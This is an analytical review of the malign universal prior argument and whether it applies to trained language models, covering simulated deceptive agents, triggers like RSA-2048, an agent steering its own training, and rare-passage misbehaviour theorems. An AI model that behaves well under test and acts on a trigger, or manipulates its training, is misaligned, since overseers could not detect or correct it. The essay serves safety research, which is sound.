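In August 2022, Charlie Steiner argued that the universal prior is malign but that this is no big deal. Cleo Nardo at first thought that Christiano's argument had little relevance to practical AI, but then looked for a way to connect the two in a December 2022 post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*.

In Nardo's example, someone finds a box with a big red button and suspects that it makes ice cream, but pressing the button would release hostile creatures called gremlins. The finder gives an ideal predictor every known fact about the box and asks whether it is an ice-cream maker. Some of the programs in the predictor's mixture simulate universes with gremlins who foresee this question. These gremlins send the simulated finder a box that looks the same but really does make ice cream. The programs fit all the evidence and support the answer "yes",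 so they raise the predicted probability that the real box makes ice cream, and the finder may press the button.

Nardo doubted that this matters in practice for three reasons. A program can shift the probability only by about 2 to the power of minus its length, which is insignificant for a long program. Nobody can build the ideal predictor. The argument also has gremlins in an imaginary universe influencing ours without any signal passing between the two universes, and Nardo was suspicious of that kind of reasoning.

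The doubt about size is weaker than it seems, since only the relative weights of the programs that fit the facts matter.

Nardo responded to the doubt about computing by describing another impossible predictor and then a possible one. The impossible one simulates every possible world, counts those that match the evidence, and calculates the share of them in which the box makes ice cream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 worlds match and the box makes ice cream in 100 of them. Without interference, the answer is 10%. If gremlins arrange 50 more matching worlds in which the box really makes ice cream, the answer rises to 150 out of 1,050, or 14%. If they arrange 4,000, it rises to 82%.

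Nardo calls this a level-1 leak, in which the gremlins stay inside their simulated world and change what is true there. In a level-2 leak, they break out into the machine's software, for instance because of poor barriers between simulations, and write in an answer of 99%. In a level-3 leak, they get out of the machine altogether, perhaps through an internet connection or by using a smaller leak to get the finder to press the button. The machine might also "simulate" things by building and poking them, as scientists do in experiments.

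The predictor could be a future language model. It can reason about a machine that simulates all worlds, even though it can't simulate them itself. Nardo describes three ways the model might interpret the question about the box.

| What the model estimates | If the imagined machine has a level-1 leak | If it has a level-2 or level-3 leak |
|---|---|---|
| In how many worlds the box makes ice cream | Honest answer | Honest answer |
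| In how many worlds a machine simulating that world would report an ice-cream maker | Slightly too high | Slightly too high |
| What a machine simulating every world would report as its total | Slightly too high | About 99% |

In the last two rows, reasoning about gremlins distorts the model's answer, even though no gremlins are simulated. The model only has to read the same blog post by Christiano that Nardo read and reason as he did, which Nardo thought was well within reach of practical AI.

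The argument keeps all five of Christiano's steps, but only as claims about an imagined machine. For the argument to apply to the language model, the agents must be a problem for that machine, and the model must predict the machine's answer instead of answering the question itself. Nardo thought it likely that simulating the world and simulating a simulator are "equally valid generalisations" from the training data.

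The argument for that is weak. No training text records the output of a machine that simulates every world, so a model could learn to imitate one only if doing so scored well on ordinary text. The simulated agents would also have to behave well on all the training text and act only later, as in step 5. Proponents would then have to explain why training would produce a model that predicts by imitating such a machine when estimating directly gives the same score with less computation.

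Nardo described two existing safeguards, stopping a language model from simulating agents in detail and preventing crudely simulated agents from influencing people through it. Nardo argued that these might not be paranoid enough because the leak could be in a machine that the model only imagines. The post offered no further safeguard. If the worry is right, a useful test would be to ask a model which of the three quantities it is estimating, though its account of its own reasoning may not be accurate.

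### An agent that ordinary text calls up

The writer known as janus published *Simulators* in September 2022, but the ideas had circulated earlier, and Arun Jose had already built on them in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022). In this view, a language model is best understood as a simulator of whatever produces text, and the characters and authors whose words it predicts are called simulacra. Simulacra may have goals that the simulator does not share.

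Suppose a prompt contains the first half of a swindler's letter to a widow. A good predictor completes it with a skilful lie, but the simulated swindler is trying to deceive the widow, not the person using the model. Jose adds that the model picks outcomes by how likely they are, so when asked about somebody who wants a lot of paperclips, it describes a trip to a shop rather than a machine that turns the world into paperclips.

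This claim shares one idea with the older argument, that a predictor without goals can produce output that comes from agents with goals. This is step 1, where computing a world also computes its inhabitants. The claim doesn't involve simple universes or steps 2 to 5. The swindler doesn't know about the model, has no output channel to find, doesn't depend on having a short description, and isn't waiting for the right moment. The model simulates a swindler because the prompt calls for one. This can happen even if the universal prior isn't malign, and a perfect predictor of human text would do it too.

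The main safeguard is to choose carefully whose words the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a prompt which sets up a conversation and ends with "AI:" leads the model to predict an AI, and that this AI may not be safe. They would have the model predict the most useful human output instead. The same care applies when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the model is a predictor, trusting each step means trusting the reasoner it was predicting when it wrote that step.

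Some readers doubted that these models would run anything like a simulation. One commenter on Jermyn's post noted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't simulate how a protein folds. The commenter suggested that a superhuman language model might also predict without simulating, by comparing many theories as a forecaster does, and argued that simulating even one history of two thousand years would take an unrealistic amount of computation. Jermyn replied that he used "simulation" loosely, for predictions that look as if they came from one. He imagined a model that knows human thought patterns well and knows basic physical facts, such as that bodies are fragile, but knows nothing about individual cells.

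That answer is enough for the swindler's letter, which can deceive a reader whether or not anything in the network resembles a swindler, and for the paper from 2040. It isn't enough for claims that a simulated agent could notice its situation and act on it, because those are true only if some process in the network does the noticing.

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that a capable model has to represent more than the author of a text, because what people write depends on the people and events around them. The model would probably represent these in less detail the further they are from the author.

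Treutlein worried that the simulator might itself become an agent. It already contains what it needs to model planners, so it may not have to learn much more to start planning. He hoped to prevent this by training models to be myopic, meaning that they optimize only for their next prediction. Suppose a model has learned from texts about fruit to favor the word "banana". If it is myopic, it writes "banana" at once, even in texts about other things, and training removes the preference. If it also optimizes for later predictions, it might avoid overusing the word during training in order to keep the preference. Here the manipulating agent would be the trained network itself, a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described in 2019.

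Jose brought steps 2 and 5 back into the claim by supposing that a simulated agent cares about the world outside its simulation. Some people who wonder whether they live in a simulation have preferences about what lies outside it. An agent like that could behave perfectly until it saw a sign that its words would reach the real world. Lukas had worried about unfactored numbers like RSA-2048, and its factors might be such a sign because nobody could fake them in a test. Testers could try telling the agent that someone knows the factors, but the agent could use many other signs, and testers can't try them all.

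Jose also considered whether such an agent could influence training. If the agent wanted more toxic language in the real world, it might keep its simulated world unusually polite. The model would then predict toxic training texts badly, and training would adjust the model to expect more of them. Jose wasn't sure this would work, since the same adjustments might remove the agent's influence.

It is hard to tell how likely these agents are. Jose observed that people who take the simulation hypothesis seriously still mostly live as if it were false. A simulated agent might have stronger grounds for suspicion, though, especially if the prompt describes a very improbable world. As a safeguard, Jose proposed adding conditions to the prompt, such as describing the researcher as highly sceptical of arguments about simulations. He acknowledged that each added condition may make the predicted world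 less like the ordinary one. By the 2040 paper's arithmetic, that would also raise the chance that a hostile AI had written the reply.

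## Where trained networks differ from the ideal predictor

In an August 2022 post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner wrote that he thought the malignness of the universal prior doesn't matter for AI safety, because the systems people build are too unlike the ideal predictor. His initial intuition was that the prior isn't particularly malign, since there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating. He changed his mind about that after estimating the description lengths, but still thought it didn't matter for safety.

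Steiner's estimate compares two kinds of program that print everything one person observes, about 10^16 bits over 80 years. One kind computes our universe and picks out that person, and the other computes a different universe whose inhabitants copy the data. He guessed that the two universes have laws of similar length, perhaps a few hundred bits. Most of the difference in program length comes from picking out one observer among all the similar ones that quantum chance produces. He found this hard to quantify, but noted that listening to a Geiger counter for a few years already supplies about 10^8 random bits.

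The manipulators save most of these bits if few people use the ideal predictor. If only one person in our universe ever consults it, "the user of the predictor in that universe" almost completely describes that person. If every similar observer has consulted it, the manipulators have to pick one out of the same crowd and lose their advantage. Steiner added that somebody unusual, such as the first person to base a crucial decision on the predictor, would again be easy to single out.

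He had also already answered a difficulty that nostalgebraist raised two years later, that no program can simulate people who own an uncomputable predictor. The manipulators can simulate those people until they first consult the predictor. After that, the manipulators can follow each possible answer separately, which adds one bit to their message for every bit of the answer. Rival programs need the same extra bits, because they can't predict the answers either.

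The argument so far assumes that someone has an ideal predictor, which nobody does. A trained network has a different prior, is selected by a different process, and has far less computation, and any agent inside it would have much less to gain. People dispute how much each difference matters.

### Program length and the bias of a network

A network has no list of programs to weigh, but its architecture and training make some functions likelier than others. Sterkenburg describes an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, published in 2025, that measured this bias before any training. They used a network that computes Boolean functions, which turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. They set the network's weights at random and looked at how often each function came up. Simple functions came up far more often, and the probability of a function f roughly followed

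$$P(f) \approx 2^{-\tilde{K}(f)}$$

where K̃ is a measure of complexity based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. The pattern hardly changed when they drew the weights from a different distribution.

The formula resembles the universal prior, with K̃ in place of program length, but the replacement matters a great deal for Christiano's argument. Lempel-Ziv compression works by finding repeated passages, so it can't compress the digits of pi, although a short program prints them. It also can't shorten a string by describing it as what the inhabitants of a simple universe would write after billions of years. The agents get their weight in the universal prior because their strings can be described that way. If a network's bias is closer to Lempel-Ziv than to program length, a deceptive continuation gets no extra probability for being produced by a simple universe.

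Other work points back towards program length. Developers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step and so favours networks with small weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks,

$$\frac{W(f)\,\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } K(f) \text{ grows}$$

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. W(f) measures how small the weights of a network that computes f can be, and is roughly the number of nonzero weights in the sparsest such network. The logarithm appears because that network stores most of its information in the positions of its nonzero weights, and specifying one of n positions takes about log n bits. A function whose shortest program has a million bits therefore needs about 50,000 nonzero weights.

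Musat's theorem implies that the network with the smallest weights is close to the shortest program, which might simulate a universe with agents in it, but this result may not carry over to ordinary trained networks. The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers in a loop for as long as they need, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't do. Gradient descent also may never reach the network with the smallest weights. Musat's preliminary analysis considers all the weight settings that fit the data, and suggests that weighting them by a common prior, such as the Gaussian, probably doesn't reproduce the universal prior.

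The theorem is also too coarse for this purpose, because it shows only that the fraction tends to one as functions get more complex. If the fraction were 0.99 for a million-bit program, about 10,000 bits would still be unaccounted for, and a few dozen bits may decide whether the agents or the intended generator prevails.

### What "approximation" carries over

Researchers disagree on whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, as two paper titles show: *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* takes a middle position on transformers, the type of network used in GPT models. Solomonoff induction and transformers both predict the next symbol from the sequence so far. But Solomonoff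 induction averages over programs, while a transformer learns a finite set of operations on vectors, and the two are not mathematically equivalent in general.

Sterkenburg thinks we learn almost nothing about a prediction method when it is called an approximation of the universal prior. The usual way to approximate the prior is to limit the length and running time of the programs. But for any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine that runs only that method within the limits. The method then counts as an approximation, even if it always predicts 0. No computable approximation keeps the ideal predictor's guarantee of convergence.

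Sterkenburg also sees little practical guidance in the ideal. There are infinitely many universal priors, one for each universal machine, and the theory doesn't identify which one to approximate or which approximation does better with limited resources. The remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather researchers study the assumptions built into each learning method and the kinds of data they suit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a similar gap in accounts that explain the success of networks by their preference for simple models. Classical learning theory defined simplicity for whole classes of models and proved that it helps them generalize. The newer accounts define it for individual models and have no such proof.

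In a 2023 argument that Sterkenburg cites, the philosopher Neth showed that two computable approximations of universal priors may never come to agree. Exact universal priors do converge, which is the standard reply to the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary. But for any computable approximation p, a construction that goes back to Putnam gives a computable sequence D that p never predicts better than by guessing, so p assigns the whole of D a probability of zero. Another approximation, q, may assign D a positive probability. If so, q must also assign some probability to p and q approaching complete disagreement on the same data, which means an arbitrary initial choice can matter forever.

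Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network will discard bad hypotheses if it gets enough data. Even if the universal prior is malign, calling a network an approximation of it isn't enough to show that the network is malign too. That would require showing that the network's own inductive bias favours malign hypotheses.

A related argument considers goals instead of programs. It assumes that an advanced AI amounts to a good model of the world plus a goal, and that training selects among goals by how well an AI with each goal scores. The prior over goals is malign if most of the probability falls on goals that deceiving people would help achieve. Supporters argue that such goals are simple and very numerous.

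One sceptic replied in 2022 that naive counting would also prove that networks can't generalize, even though they can. For example, a Boolean function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. After a network has seen the correct output for 64 inputs, 2^64 functions still fit, and on any unseen input half of them give 0 and half give 1. If every function counted equally, the network could only guess. Trained networks often do much better, so the network's bias toward some functions matters more than the number of functions that fit.

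The reply is good against raw counts, but it doesn't establish how a network's bias is spread over goals. The sceptic also said they knew of no case where the complexity of code had predicted how a learning system behaves. Mingard and colleagues have since come closer to finding one, though only for a compression measure and very small functions. Christiano had guessed the opposite in his 2020 posts, that in networks too the simplest route to a good prior involves something goal-directed.

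### One network in place of a mixture

Solomonoff induction gives every program a weight from the start, including those that simulate agents, so it doesn't have to search for them. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, so a learned optimizer can appear only if a series of small steps leads to it. The loss doesn't favor a half-formed agent that doesn't yet improve the predictions.

However, a single network can learn to weigh many hypotheses as it reads. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* sets out the reason. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a source ν, drawn at random with probability w_ν. The network with the lowest possible loss then predicts

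$$\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(x_{<t})\, \nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The best prediction is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by each source's original probability and how well it has fitted the text so far. For example, if half the training sequences are all zeros and the other half are fair coin flips, then after three zeros the all-zero source has 8/9 of the weight and the coin has 1/9. The best prediction therefore gives another zero a probability of about 94%. The network's parameters stay fixed while it reads, so all the updating happens in its computation.

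In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random programs to test how well they could approximate the ideal predictor. They wrote a simple universal language with seven instructions and generated programs in it at random. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences (500,000 batches of 128). For comparison, they also trained networks on two other kinds of data.

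| Training and test data | Standard of comparison | Result on sequences of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sources where the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols | A known algorithm that predicts these sources as well as possible | The largest transformers and LSTMs (an older type that reads one symbol at a time) about matched it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The other networks | The largest transformers did best by a clear margin |
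| Output of random programs | An upper limit on the loss of the ideal predictor | All networks did better than the limit |

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the limit is loose and a network can beat it while doing much worse than Solomonoff induction. But Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated the limit from the programs that produced the data, and the networks never saw those programs. Larger networks generally did better. Transformers trained on random programs did slightly better than random guessing on the algorithmic tasks. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers did badly, while LSTMs did much better. The researchers could not guarantee that their networks are universal, as the ideal predictor is.

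A single network can therefore behave like a mixture, and the difference in selection doesn't by itself rule out agents among the hypotheses it weighs. But the hypotheses in this experiment included no agents. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a randomly sampled program could in principle print a chess program or the works of Shakespeare, but is extremely unlikely to. Simulating a universe in which life evolves would take far more than 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells.

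A language model learns its prior over sources from text that people wrote, so an author or a style gains weight by explaining some of that text, however long its description as a program. A simulator who supplies ordinary text throughout training and alters it later would explain nothing in the training text beyond what ordinary authors already explain. It could gain weight only through the way the network generalizes to new cases. Grau-Moya and colleagues allow that language models' ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples could be read as a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. If that ability keeps growing, a model might come to consider sources unlike anything in its training text.

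### A fixed amount of computation

Steiner's first reason for dismissing the problem was that our approximations of the ideal predictor, such as gradient descent on networks of fixed size, leave out what they can't simulate. The manipulators need enormous computing power, whereas a transformer passes each token, or piece of text, through the same number of layers.

Even for the ideal predictor, one commenter on Steiner's post doubted that a simple universe could offer its inhabitants so much computing power. Steiner answered with a short program that runs every possible program in turn, giving each more and more steps. The commenter replied that such a search takes more than exponential time to get anywhere, and that this work must be done before the output is read.

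A network can simulate longer computations than its number of layers suggests. Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that a network would naively need about s layers to reproduce a machine that runs for s steps. But with shortcuts, a transformer can represent a million-step run of a machine with fixed memory using on the order of 20 layers. A language model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, so that each further token adds another pass through the network. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small transformer to execute random, meaningless programs in a simplified language that can express any computation. The transformer then correctly ran human-written programs, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles.

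The limit therefore applies to each token, not to a whole answer, but it still rules out simulating universes. A model with 100 layers that writes a million tokens of notes runs about 10^8 layers in sequence, while a detailed simulation of a universe like ours might take 10^120 steps. A trained network could take the manipulators into account only by reasoning about them in general terms, as Kosoy's Holy One does.

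Steiner thought this wouldn't work either, because it is hard to learn what the manipulators would do without running their program. A reader asked whether an AI that expects simple things could work out what the manipulators most probably want. Steiner replied that beings in a simple universe needn't have simple desires, and gave humans as an example. He thought it was harder still to predict an output from those desires, since the output is usually only a string of bits with unclear long-run effects. He allowed for exceptions. If a bomb would destroy the universe when the predictor printed a 1, one might expect the manipulators to avoid printing a 1.

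General reasoning about simulators would give a next-token predictor no reason to prefer one ordinary word to another. The oracle in Matolcsi's story needed only a slightly better than even guess about what simulators want, which seems to count against Steiner, but it answered a single question about war or surrender, where each answer had an obvious consequence. A next-token predictor chooses probabilities for thousands of small pieces of text, and hardly any of those choices resemble the oracle's. Reasoning about simulators might matter for a prompt that asks for a yes or no on a momentous question.

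A commenter under nostalgebraist's post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* gave another reply to Steiner's point, arguing that if every real prediction algorithm turned out to favour fast computations, theorists could redo the argument to account for that. The commenter also denied that every such algorithm has this bias, because people accept theories of physics that would take far too long to run, such as quantum mechanics, and use them through approximations. A network might also give credence to a hypothesis it could never compute. This shows that a reasoner with limited computation can take slow hypotheses seriously, but it doesn't show that training would teach a network to do so.

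### What an agent in a network could gain

Steiner granted that optimizers might arise inside large networks, but thought that studying them teaches little about the malign universal prior, and vice versa. Agents in the universal prior are a by-product of running a world for long enough, and they matter because their world has so much computing power. An agent arises in a network because planning is a good way to solve problems, so the argument there depends on the agent being useful.

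The universal prior also puts no limit on how much its agents compute, whereas an agent inside a network has to use the network's weights and layers. Any weights and layers it uses for its own aims are unavailable for prediction, and weight decay tends to shrink weights that don't improve prediction.

The training text already exists when the network predicts it, and no reader acts on the predictions. Suppose a network's best estimate of the probability of the true next word is 60%, but it outputs 30% to influence someone. Its loss on that word rises from 0.74 bits to 1.74 bits, the next update adjusts the network to reduce the distortion, and no later gain offsets the added loss. Ordinary training on text therefore never rewards a network for influencing its readers, though it can fail to penalize a tendency to do so.

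How much it can overlook is the subject of the main results in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Let η be the number of bits by which a trained predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture. Averaged over all sources in proportion to their weight, the extra prediction error is only of the order of η. For one particular source with weight w, however, the total squared error can reach about

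$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

For a source with a weight of one in a million, the ideal mixture has a total error of at most about 14. A predictor that falls short of the ideal by only a hundredth of a bit can have an error of about 11,000 on the same source. The proof uses a predictor that behaves normally except after an opening passage to which the mixture assigns a very low probability. After that passage, the predictor replaces its next N predictions with coin flips. If the passage has a probability of one in a billion and N is 1,000, this adds at most a millionth of a bit to the expected loss.

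A network that manipulated its readers only after a rare passage would affect its training score as little as one that guessed at random there. This extends the sceptic's worry about Solomonoff's error bounds to predictors that only approximate the ideal, and it requires neither a simple universe nor competition between program lengths. But the theorem proves only that such predictors exist within the tolerance. Random guessing after a rare passage is a much more likely fault than planned manipulation, and training does not favour manipulation over guessing. The network's inductive bias determines which fault it ends up with.

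Another theorem in the same paper suggests a partial remedy. If people use the predictor on a new mix of sources in which no source is more than C times as common as in training, the error is at most of the order of log C + Cη. With C at 1,000 and η at a hundredth of a bit, that is about 20. Developers can keep C small by adding training examples of rare but important situations. But they have to know what those situations are, and they may not think of a passage that signals a real opportunity to an agent.

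The argument about rewards is weaker against Kosoy's claim that the problem threatens any sufficiently capable Cartesian reasoner. In that version, the network needs no aims of its own and gains nothing. It comes to believe that it is in a simulation and predicts accordingly. This can happen in a next-token predictor only if its probabilities come from reasoning about who supplies its inputs. The ordinary hypothesis makes the same predictions on all the training text with less computation, so training provides some pressure against such reasoning and none towards it. That pressure may be weak in a model that reasons at length anyway, especially when a prompt raises the subject.

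A commenter under Steiner's post described a similar case that doesn't involve the universal prior. An AI much smarter than us might work out the structure of all possible universes and find that most observers like us live in simulations, where vast numbers of lives depend on whether we do some particular thing. The commenter wasn't worried, for three reasons. There may be no way to choose between equally plausible ways of weighting the universes. Even a superintelligent AI probably couldn't discover what the simulators want. An AI could also adopt a policy of never giving in to threats and never checking whether it is in a simulation. Steiner basically agreed, though he was unsure whether we should care about all those universes.

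The last of these reasons applies only to a system that chooses a policy, which a next-token predictor doesn't do. Its training would have to produce the same indifference to simulators. Training on ordinary text may do this by default, since considering simulators never improves predictions of such text, but nobody has tested whether the indifference lasts as models become better at reasoning.

The experiments with networks as universal predictors don't settle whether purely predictive networks contain agents with their own aims. Grau-Moya and colleagues measured prediction, and the later work on running programs measured whether a transformer executes them correctly. Neither was designed to detect such an agent, and neither provides direct evidence of one. Experiments on models trained further by reinforcement learning concern another mechanism, because that training can reward a model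 for the results of its actions.
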